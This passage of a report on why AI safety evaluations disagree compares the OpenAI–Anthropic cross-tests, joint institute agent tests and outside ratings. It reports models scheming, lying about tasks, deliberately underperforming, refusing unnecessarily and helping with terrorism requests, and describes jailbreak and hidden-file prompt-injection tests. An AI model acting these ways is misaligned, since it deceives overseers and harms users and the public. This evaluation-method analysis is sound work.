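| national institutes, third exercise (fraud and leaks) | same two | same tasks, translated | same rule, different annotators for each language |
| political even-handedness | few in common | each evaluator's own | each evaluator's own |
| company safety ratings | none (the ratings are of companies) | each organization's own criteria | each organization's own |

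### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and on its own models for comparison. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that normally surround the models. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out that the two reports aren't directly comparable because each company used its own procedures. The exercise is therefore a poor way to rank the models, but a useful example of how two evaluators test the same ones.

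Both companies examined resistance to misuse, deceptive behaviour and refusals, and their findings about o3 agree. OpenAI (2025) found that o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, such as lying about a task or deliberately underperforming, and that Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 was better aligned than Opus 4 on most of the dimensions Anthropic tested. Anthropic had no commercial reason to want that result. Both companies also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 weak at resisting misuse.

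OpenAI and Anthropic got different results when they tested o4-mini for misuse. OpenAI used StrongREJECT, disguising each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, such as translating it or adding distracting instructions. On this test, o4-mini was about as robust as o3. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, o4-mini was much more willing than o3 or either Claude model to help with requests about drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often with little persuasion. Some of those conversations began with permissive instructions from a simulated developer. Both findings may be right, because a model could learn to recognize a disguised request and still comply when an apparently legitimate developer has told it to be helpful. VentureBeat reported that o4-mini resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and, a few paragraphs later, that it gave detailed help with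 terrorism, but didn't mention the contrast.

The models' ranking reverses even more sharply for refusals. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 refused far fewer and made more false statements. In Anthropic's tests, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% of extreme scenarios, and Sonnet 4 had less than 1%. Which model looks overcautious therefore depends on which report one reads. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were declining to state facts they were unsure of, whereas Anthropic was counting unnecessary refusals to do something. Using the word "refusal" for both is a jingle error that a developer can detect by reading the test items.

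#### Errors in the scoring

Some of the apparent differences came from the raters. On StrongREJECT, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read many of the responses marked as failures, they concluded that most of this gap came from errors by the AI rater. In one prompt, a landlord who despises babies, old people and disabled people asks how to turn them away politely without breaking the law. Sonnet 4 refused outright, which the rater counted as a success. Opus 4 told the landlord to judge applicants on income and rental history and to treat everyone the same, which the rater counted as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models, because the rater often missed refusals phrased as polite redirections.

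The way OpenAI combines scores probably made the problem worse. Its main score on this test covers only the tenth of responses that the same AI rater judged most harmful. Suppose a model gives 1,200 responses and the rater wrongly marks 30 safe ones as complete failures. These errors lower the average over all responses by 2.5 points. But all 30 would fall in the worst tenth, which has only 120 responses, so they could lower the reported score by up to 25 points. An evaluator who reports worst cases therefore needs a more accurate rater than one who reports averages.

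The scheming results also depend on how the rates are aggregated. OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times and averaged the rates. Because a high rate in one scenario can dominate this average, OpenAI also reported the number of scenarios in which each model's rate was zero, below 5%, and below 50%.

#### Which items, and built against whom

In another OpenAI test, a model acts as a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer, and a user tries to talk it into doing so. Sonnet 4 without reasoning and o3 were the two best models, but they failed on different prompts. Sonnet 4 was better than o3 at resisting appeals to authority or pity, such as an order from a programme director or a plea from a student with an urgent exam. But it tended to accept claims that the rules had changed during the conversation, which o3 resisted. Two evaluators testing this same attribute would therefore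 rank the models differently if one wrote more prompts of the first kind and the other wrote more of the second.

The scores also depended on whether the test included a separate message from the developer, which OpenAI's models accept in addition to the system message that Claude models use. OpenAI left it out to test both companies' models under the same conditions. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. A business that uses GPT-4.1 with a developer message would therefore get a better tutor than the published comparison suggests.

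Some of OpenAI's tests probably put its own models at a disadvantage. For its test of conflicts between a system message and a user, human attackers had searched for conversations that broke OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. Claude's models did better than o3, which OpenAI says is to be expected because the conversations targeted its own models. OpenAI had also developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models. If a company keeps adding items that its current model fails, its test will be unusually hard for that model and perhaps easier for a competitor's.

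Anthropic's procedure may have favored its own models, which is the more familiar kind of bias. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that the evaluation relied heavily on Claude models for summarizing and scoring, and that its software didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. This likely bias makes o3's good result more convincing and o4-mini's poor result less so. Rescoring Anthropic's transcripts with OpenAI's own rater would have made the o4-mini result more secure by separating the effect of the scoring from that of the conversations.

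#### No repeat in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing on a second round of testing each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* that the contract would have been legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays that they abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's plausible but speculative explanation is that lawyers may have worried about trade secrets and about liability, because a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning can't claim ignorance.

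Anthropic has continued to publish simulations in which AI agents alter records or mislabel transcripts. But these have only one evaluator, so nobody can tell whether another would have scored the models the same way. The 2025 results are also old. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the companies published them, and all six models have since had several successors.

### National institutes run the same tests

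The international network of AI safety institutes took nearly the opposite approach and gave its members the same tests. The network links government bodies that evaluate AI, and it has run three joint exercises. For the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports what happened on two of them:

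| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD2.0 (reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Each GSM8K question has one correct answer, so the institutes had no room to disagree about what they were measuring. All three gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Their scores still differed at first by more than five points. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer and to the limit on the length of the reasoning. After they corrected these settings, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the errors it had originally counted came from the procedure rather than the model's mathematics.

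Three expert teams' scores on school arithmetic can differ by more than five points, so a gap of that size between two fairness tests may come from different settings. It doesn't need to be explained by values until someone has compared those settings.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 was larger, and debugging could not remove it because nobody had made a mistake. The benchmark includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, so the institutes used it to test whether a model invents answers. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of what the model gives is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gives):

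F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples. The Singaporean institute added four examples, while the American institute gave detailed instructions, asked the model to reason step by step, and spent longer improving its prompt. The American score measures what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would see. Either could be the right figure, depending on the purpose. The institutes therefore reported how the score varied across prompting strategies and suggested that evaluators register their methods in advance.

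The exercise included only one model, so it can't show whether the institutes would have ranked several models in different orders. They might have, if weaker models gain more from detailed instructions than stronger ones do.

#### Languages and annotators

The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders. The institutes' report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), separately analyzes nine languages besides English, including Cantonese and Telugu. The institutes used one AI model as an automated rater in this exercise and two in the third.

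The third exercise tested AI agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the first part in detail in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The institutes collected 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, mostly from existing benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight languages. Two models performed the tasks with simulated tools. Two other models judged the results, and then people who knew the language also judged them.

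A pass means something different in each type of task. If the user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, the agent passes only by refusing. If the user asks for something harmless but a file contains a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, the agent has to ignore it without refusing the user's request. The overall pass rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, much as an average of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks does.

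The rule also mixes safety with competence. On some tasks, an agent fails if it can't operate the tools. Annotators can mark a response "NA" when a technical fault makes it impossible to judge, but the pass rate still includes that task in the total. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and annotators mark 20 as NA, its pass rate is 60%, whereas an evaluator who excluded the NA tasks would report 75%. Agents probably produce more such faults in languages they are less fluent in, so counting NA tasks could make an agent look less safe in Telugu when it is mainly less able.

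The languages are also difficult to compare because each institute annotated and analysed its own, so a difference between, say, French and Hindi could come from the agent, the translation or stricter annotators. In the terms of generalizability theory, language and rater are confounded. A crossed design would need some bilingual annotators to score the same tasks in both languages. The AI judges don't solve the problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that automated judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and one of the two judges supports only English, according to its developer. The exercise may also have understated how much the AI judges and people disagree, because the annotators could see the judges' verdicts and may have deferred to them.

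The exercise was less of an independent replication than its list of nine participants suggests. The part on fraud and leaks was closer to a single evaluation with several teams of raters, because Singapore ran the main tests and supplied the annotation guide. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in all three exercises. Australia also ran tests in both later exercises, France and Korea tried variations of the third, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and their tools but ran no models. Seah and colleagues say that the purpose was to improve methods and that the scores were secondary.

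The companies' exchange and the institutes' exercises have complementary limitations. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own test items, so a disagreement between their results could have almost any cause. The institutes shared their items, so they could trace a difference in results to a token limit, but they could not learn whether nine teams working separately would have written similar tests of fraud.

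### Three measures of political even-handedness

Several groups have independently published tests of political even-handedness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from a left-wing and a right-wing position, and a Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics and checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, instead asked roughly 10,000 Americans which way the answers of 24 models leaned.

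These three definitions can give different results for the same model. A model could write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage, which would earn full marks on Anthropic's paired prompts, and still answer a plain question about the minimum wage in a way most readers find left-wing. Perceived slant also depends on the readers. If public opinion moved to the right, the same answers would seem more left-wing, but the score on the paired prompts would stay the same.

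Anthropic's test covers models from several companies. It also reports how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses, and these measures rank the models differently:

| Model | Even-handedness | Mentions opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

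Llama 4 scores far below Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness but mentions opposing views slightly more often. An evaluator that defined even-handedness as mentioning opposing views would have ranked Llama 4 above Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI tested only its own models, so nobody can compare its ranking with Anthropic's. GPT-5, the one clear overlap, scored 89% on Anthropic's test, below every other model in the table except Llama 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use show signs of political bias. That estimate isn't directly comparable with the 89% score, because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, while all of Anthropic's prompts do.

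The study of perceived slant partly matches Anthropic's results. Its respondents saw Google's models as the least slanted and OpenAI's as the most left-leaning, and in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini came first and GPT-5 second from the bottom. The results differ for xAI, whose models respondents rated the second most left-leaning, while Grok 4 came second in Anthropic's test. xAI released Grok 4 after the study, so the difference could be because the company changed the model's politics in between or because the tests differ.

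Both companies also have a stake in these results, since each trains its models towards the even-handedness it measures and uses its own model as the rater. When Anthropic checked its rater, GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the cases, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. Two other companies' models scored slightly higher than Claude, so the test doesn't simply favor Anthropic's own model. The definition of even-handedness is harder to check than the rater, because a company that trains for symmetrical answers and then scores symmetry will tend to do well even if every rater is unbiased. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes similar doubts about the independence of outside evaluators, whose work with OpenAI and Anthropic is growing.

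### Grades for companies

Some organizations grade the companies instead of the models. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For its AI Safety Index, it collects public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of experts gives each company a letter grade in each of six domains, such as governance and plans for controlling very powerful systems. The institute converts the letters into numbers and averages them. Only one domain uses test results for models, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a whistleblower policy without changing any model.

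SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only how well companies manage risk and gives each a percentage. Both organizations published ratings in July 2025, so their ratings can be compared for the same month. The table also includes ratings from the index's December 2025 edition.

| Company | Safety Index, July 2025 | Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 35% |
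| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 20% |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 18% |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 22% |

The two July rankings correlate at 0.7. They agree on the top two companies, but one ranks Meta third and the other ranks it last. With only five companies, that much agreement could be due to chance. The ratings also rely on many of the same public documents, which would make them more likely to agree even if the graders judged poorly.

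The lower grades are close enough for one panel member to change the order. In December the panel had eight experts, and xAI was 0.07 points ahead of Meta. If one expert had raised Meta's overall grade from a D to a C−, or about 0.7 points, Meta's average would have risen by about 0.09, putting it ahead of xAI. The gap between Anthropic and Meta is more than twenty times the gap between xAI and Meta, so no single expert could have reversed it.

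## How far apart are independent teams that each design a test of the same question?

The institutes' joint exercises did not show whether teams working separately would have written similar tests. Psychologists and economists have studied this directly in human subjects. They give many teams the same question, let each team design its own test independently, and randomly assign participants to the tests. Random assignment rules out a common explanation for conflicting results, that the teams studied different kinds of people.

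Most of these tests measure the effect of a change, such as adding competition, and don't score anyone on an attribute. So the closest parallel in AI is two evaluators who find opposite effects from the same change to a system.

### Five questions, 64 tests

In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) recruited 15 teams to test five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and prejudice. Up to 13 teams supplied tests for each question. Each question came from a then-unpublished study that had found an effect, and the teams writing new tests knew neither the study's method nor the direction of its result. Including the original materials, the project had 64 tests. About 7,500 Americans each took one randomly chosen test per question, and a second sample of about the same size then repeated the exercise.

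Effects are measured in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The spread in the table is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects across tests, after allowing for sampling error.

| Question (first sample) | Average effect | Spread between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Do people admit to automatic prejudice? | 0.07 | 0.53 |
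| Do extreme opening offers reduce trust in a negotiator? | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| Do people morally praise someone who works without needing the money? | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Do people object to doping more because the league bans it than because the law does? | 0.07 | 0.20 |

For the fifth question, whether people who judge by moral rules are happier than those who judge by consequences, the results were correlations instead, and they averaged only 0.06.

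For four of the five questions, different teams' tests produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. In the second sample, this happened for three of the five. The question about doping had the narrowest range of effects in either sample, from −0.37 to 0.26.

Sampling error accounted for only 1% to 24% of the variance among tests of the same question in the first sample. Landy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the 64 effects in the first sample and those in the second. This somewhat overstates how stable each test's results are, because some questions produce larger effects than others regardless of who writes the test. But it still suggests that each test produces fairly stable results, and that results differ from test to test.

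Landy and colleagues replicated all five original findings when they reused the original materials and combined the two samples. But three of the five had little or no support across the full set of tests. For example, the original test of prejudice measured whether people agreed that they "sometimes" have prejudiced gut reactions they can't prevent. Such a mild statement is easy to agree with, and people didn't admit the same thing in response to other teams' questions. Similarly, an evaluator could rerun a fairness test and get the same score twice, yet find little support for the result in tests designed by other teams.

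A few bad tests don't explain the differences either. Other scientists rated how informative each test was, and the results barely changed when Landy and colleagues dropped the 18 lowest-rated tests. No team got consistently larger effects than the others. But the scientists could partly predict the results from the materials alone. The average forecasts of 141 of them correlated with the actual effects at 0.71, and they could also partly predict how results differed between tests of the same question. So a developer who reads two evaluators' items before looking at the scores may be able to guess which evaluator will be harsher.

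The true spread could be larger than these figures suggest, because Landy and colleagues found the teams through their own professional networks and asked for simple online tests that took no more than five minutes.

### Forty-five tests of moral behaviour

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many teams to design an experiment testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. They chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 teams delivered a working experiment. Each experiment had one group that competed and one that didn't. About 400 people took part in each experiment, or 18,123 in total. All the designs had to use real money and avoid deceiving participants.

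The teams still had very different ideas of what to test. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and competitors earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. The team measured morality by how much people exaggerated. In another, people competed for £10 at a dull slider task, then decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity. In a third, winners got only symbolic medals, and afterwards everyone could pay a little to raise or lower other players' earnings. Someone might well cheat in the first experiment and give generously in the second, so part of the disagreement is probably a jingle error, in which teams used the same name, "moral behaviour", for different things.

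On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an effect of −0.086. Seven designs showed significant harm at the usual 5% threshold, two showed a significant benefit and 36 showed no significant effect.

The more useful result for evaluators is the comparison between two sources of error. The average standard error of a single design, which reflects the luck of who took part, was 0.108. The standard deviation of the true effects between designs was 0.169, or 57% larger. Suppose a researcher picks one of the designs at random and runs it. Independent errors add as squares, so the result will typically miss the average of all the designs by about

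√(0.108² + 0.169²) = 0.200.

Now suppose the researcher can afford 1,600 participants instead of 400. Putting them all into one design halves the sampling error to 0.054 but leaves the design error alone. Spreading them over four designs reduces both:

| Plan | Typical error |
|---|---|
| one design, 400 participants | 0.200 |
| one design, 1,600 participants | 0.177 |
| one design, unlimited participants | 0.169 |
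| four designs, 400 participants each | 0.100 |

An ordinary confidence interval includes only sampling error, so it makes the result of a single design look much more conclusive than it is. When Huber and colleagues also included the variation between designs, the 95% range for the result of one randomly chosen design ran from −0.48 to 0.31. If the true effects follow a normal curve, about three in ten designs would show competition improving behaviour even with unlimited participants.

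Huber and colleagues could explain little of the spread. The teams rated one another's designs for quality, and these ratings explained almost none of it, although the evidence for a spread was weaker among the better-rated half. Huber and colleagues also coded what kind of moral behaviour each design measured, whether winning paid money, and whether behaving badly helped people to win. These three features explained only 6.4% of the variance between designs. Four designs had different dropout rates in their two groups, and allowing for this lowered the spread from 0.169 to 0.153. Huber and colleagues recommend finding out which features matter by varying them while holding everything else constant.

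The spread was larger in Landy and colleagues' project than in Huber and colleagues', averaging about 0.4 across both samples for the four questions in the table. Stricter rules may have made the designs in Huber and colleagues' project more alike, or the difference may come from the questions each project tested.

### Many analysts with the same data

A better-known kind of study gives every team the same data. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 146,028 player-referee pairs, and two raters had already coded the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams could choose the statistical model and which other factors to allow for, such as a player's position, but not how to measure skin tone or red cards.

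The teams' estimates still varied, with odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93 and a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that skin tone made no difference. Twenty teams found a significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant relationship. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, whereas teams in Landy and colleagues' project repeatedly found significant effects in opposite directions.

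The two ranges don't prove that analysis matters less than design. By a standard conversion, odds ratios of 0.89 and 2.93 correspond to d values of about −0.06 and 0.59. That range is as wide as the narrowest one in Landy and colleagues' data.

Huber and colleagues' project allows a fairer comparison because they analysed the same 45 experiments in two ways. The spread between designs was 0.185 when they used each team's own analysis and 0.169 when they applied one standard analysis to all the experiments, which is only about a sixth less variance. Differences in analysis therefore seem to have added little to the spread in that project. But a randomized experiment with two groups leaves analysts few choices. They had many more with the football data, where Silberzahn and colleagues counted 21 different combinations of the factors that teams controlled for.

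Some of those choices concerned what the question meant, so analysts who shared the same data could still be answering different questions. The question could be about the plain difference in red cards, which requires no allowance for anything else, or about referees' bias, which requires allowing for the possibility that dark-skinned players more often play in positions that attract fouls.

In AI evaluation, a many-analyst study would give several evaluators the same set of scored transcripts. Their results could still differ, for example if one reported the average response and another the worst tenth. But the evaluators would all share the same items and scoring rule, so the study would miss any disagreement that comes from those choices. A small spread among analysts would therefore be little evidence that separately designed tests agree.

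### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors who buy ratings of how companies treat the environment, their workers and society face much the same problem as AI developers. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six leading agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

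Berg and colleagues distinguish three reasons why two ratings of a company might differ:

- Scope is what the agencies count. One may include lobbying while another ignores it.
- Measurement is how they score something that both count. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- Weight is how much each part contributes to the overall rating.

To separate these, they obtained all 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category, then estimated the weights that best reproduced its published rating. These formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variance in the ratings, so they reproduce most agencies' ratings well.

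#### A worked example

The same division works for two evaluators of fairness. In this invented example, each score is the number of points above or below the average system's score. Both evaluators cover equal treatment and equally useful help, but only evaluator A covers stereotypes.

| Part of fairness, system P | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
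| equal treatment | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| equally useful help | 2 | 0.3 | −2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| stereotypes | 15 | 0.2 | none | none | none |

A's overall score for P is 8.6 and B's is −1.4, so the gap is 10 points. It divides as follows:

- Scope is the contribution of the part that only A covers, 0.2 × 15 = 3.
- Measurement is the gap that would remain on the shared parts if both evaluators used the same weights, 0.4 × (10 − 0) + 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 6.
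- Weight is the remainder, 10 − 3 − 6 = 1.

(The common weights here are simple averages. Berg and colleagues estimated theirs from both agencies' data together.)

One system isn't enough to judge the evaluators, because the parts can pull in different directions for different systems. Suppose there are two more:

| System | Scope | Measurement | Weight | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
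| Q | 1 | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| R | −4 | −1 | −1 | −6 |

Each source's share is its covariance with the total gap, divided by the variance of the total gap. Because the averages are zero, this means multiplying each entry by the total gap in its row, adding up the products in each column, and dividing by the sum of the squared gaps, which is 100 + 16 + 36 = 152. The products for measurement add up to 60 + 20 + 6 = 86, so its share is 57%. The shares for scope and weight are 33% and 11%. A share can be negative if one source tends to offset the others.

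#### What Berg and colleagues found

Across the 15 pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence on average, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Individual pairs differed a great deal:

| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |

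KLD and MSCI have the same owner and probably use similar data, so they are likely to disagree less about measurement. MSCI is also the only rater that scores how relevant each issue is to a company, which raises the share of disagreement due to scope in every pair that includes it. In the ten pairs without MSCI, measurement accounts for an average of 67% of the disagreement, scope for 23% and weight for 10%.

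The agencies disagreed even about plain facts. Their scores on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, which is public record, correlated at only 0.59. They also often agreed less on individual categories than on the broader ratings that combine them. Scores for water and energy correlated at 0.36 and 0.38 on average, compared with 0.53 for the environmental rating that includes them. Disagreements on separate categories seem to partly cancel out when an agency combines the scores. Two evaluators could similarly agree moderately well on fairness overall but give a developer conflicting advice about which part of it to fix.

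Part of the measurement problem was that an agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others too, much as Thorndike suspected of people who rated teachers. Berg and colleagues first predicted category scores from the company alone, which explained 22% of the variance. Adding a term for each combination of company and agency raised this to 38%. When they also accounted for the category, adding the same terms raised the variance explained by 15 points, so they attribute about 15% of the variation to this "rater effect". The true figure may be lower, because adding thousands of terms to a model improves its fit somewhat even if the terms are irrelevant.

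One possible cause is that agencies assign analysts to companies rather than categories, so an analyst's general impression of a company affects every score. Another is that some agencies won't give a good score on any question a company leaves unanswered, whatever the company does in practice. An evaluator of AI models who counts every refusal as a failure could create the same pattern, because a model that refuses often would get low scores on many attributes at once.

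#### How firm are the shares?

Berg and colleagues got similar results with data from 2017. When they replaced their own 64 categories with a published list of 26 broader ones, the measurement share rose to 60%. But when they used an alternative method based on regression, scope was as important as measurement. Weight mattered least in all these checks, but it is less certain that measurement matters more than scope.

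The boundary between scope and measurement also depends on how finely one sorts the indicators. Staff turnover and court cases are two measurements of one thing if both fall under "labour practices", but they are two different things if each has its own category. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that if they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had nothing in common and all the divergence would have counted as scope. An evaluator who reports that two fairness tests differ "in measurement" should therefore publish the list of categories that the claim depends on.

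Other researchers had already found similarly low correlations between the agencies, so the disagreement is well established. The later work cited here comes from members of the same team and isn't an independent check of the shares. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the ratings contain useful information despite the noise, especially about stock returns. They oppose standardizing the ratings because this would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could learn to manipulate. Berg (2025) expects the divergence to persist because sustainability, unlike creditworthiness, has no single measurable outcome. Credit ratings can be checked against whether borrowers default, but ratings of a chatbot's fairness have no equivalent outcome to be checked against.

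### Applying this to AI systems

AI evaluators could learn more from a many-designs study than psychologists can. Each participant in Landy and colleagues' project took only one test per question, because someone who took thirteen would get tired and guess the purpose. The project can show that different tests give different average effects, but not whether they would rank the same people in the same order. AI evaluators can run each model on every team's items, in a new conversation each time, and correlate the results.

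The size of the spread can't be assumed to apply to AI systems, because Cohen's d depends on how much individual people vary, and there is no reason to expect AI systems to vary by the same amount. But adding items to one evaluator's test has the same effect as adding participants to one design. It narrows the published error margin without bringing the result closer to what other evaluators would find. A developer with a fixed budget will often learn more from several short tests by separate teams than from one long test.

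One disadvantage of using AI systems as subjects instead of people is that many of them are related. Huber and colleagues had about 400 separate people for each design. An evaluator who tests 40 models may have only eight families of five, and models in a family often share training data and methods. If scores within a family correlate at 0.7, then by the formula for correlated raters, each family counts as about 1.3 independent models when estimating an average, and all 40 models count as about 11. Running the same models again, or on more items, doesn't increase that number.

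The evaluators, too, may not be independent if they borrow items from the same public benchmarks or share an AI rater. The teams in both many-designs projects designed their tests independently, but nothing guarantees that for existing AI tests. Even so, correlations among safety benchmarks with the same label are often near zero.

The division into scope, measurement and weight applies almost unchanged, as long as evaluators publish a score for each part of an attribute, not only the total. Weight may matter more for models than for companies. Changing the weights has little effect when a company that does well in one category usually does well in others. But refusing harmful requests tends to conflict with answering harmless ones, so an evaluator who weights the former more heavily could reverse the ranking of two models.

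Differences in measurement also have more possible sources in AI evaluation than in sustainability ratings. Sustainability agencies all examine the same company, whose behaviour doesn't depend on who is rating it. AI evaluators write the prompts that produce the behaviour they score, so their measurements could differ because of the prompts or because of the scoring. Evaluators could separate the two only by exchanging both prompts and scorers.

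## How can a developer find out why evaluators disagree?

Suppose a developer wants to know why system P got 92 for fairness from evaluator A and 70 from evaluator C. Noise could produce this gap, and so could differences in settings, items, scoring rules or definitions. The easiest checks are worth doing first, because they may explain the gap on their own and because the harder ones are difficult to interpret without them.

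Laboratories have long had to explain why two of them get different results from the same material. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, distinguishes two conditions for repeating a measurement. Under repeatability conditions, everything that influences the result stays constant. Under reproducibility conditions, some or all of it varies, typically because another laboratory does the work. Repeatability therefore gives the smallest spread of results and reproducibility the largest. In the standard's basic model,

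result = general mean + laboratory bias + random error.

Repeating a test in one laboratory averages out only the random error. Estimating how much laboratories differ requires several of them to measure the same sample several times each. ISO sets out this design in the second part of the standard, revised in December 2025. *Proficiency Testing*, from the Dutch measurement institute VSL, explains that internal audits alone can't detect systematic deviations that develop over time. Accreditation rules therefore often require laboratories to join proficiency tests or other interlaboratory comparisons, in which an organizer compares their results anonymously.

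The analogy is limited because ISO assumes that every laboratory measures an identical item in the same way, whereas A and C wrote different items and different scoring rules. The "laboratory bias" between them combines the effects of both differences, so the developer has to separate them.

### Compare definitions and settings

The developer should first ask both evaluators for their written definitions, items, scoring instructions and aggregation rules. If A counts identical answers as fair and C counts equally useful ones, the definitions alone could explain the disagreement. But the real cause might still be some trivial difference between the two tests.

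Next, the developer should compare the evaluators' settings. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the network of AI safety institutes), tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the prompts, the code version and whether safeguards were on. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one compresses it to save money. Changing only the settings once moved Singapore's score on school arithmetic by more than six points. If A's and C's settings differ, the developer should rerun one evaluator's test with the other's settings, and can stop there if the gap disappears.

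### Repeat each test

Suppose five identical runs of A's test on system P give 92, 90, 94, 91 and 93, and five of C's give 70, 66, 73, 69 and 72. The standard deviations are about 1.6 and 2.7. If the tests had the same true average, the difference between one run of each would stay within

1.96 × √(1.6² + 2.7²) ≈ 6 points

in 95% of cases. A gap of 22 points is far too large to be noise. (When both standard deviations equal s, the limit is about 2.8 × s. ISO covers limits of this kind in the standard's sixth part, as a way to check whether results are acceptable.)

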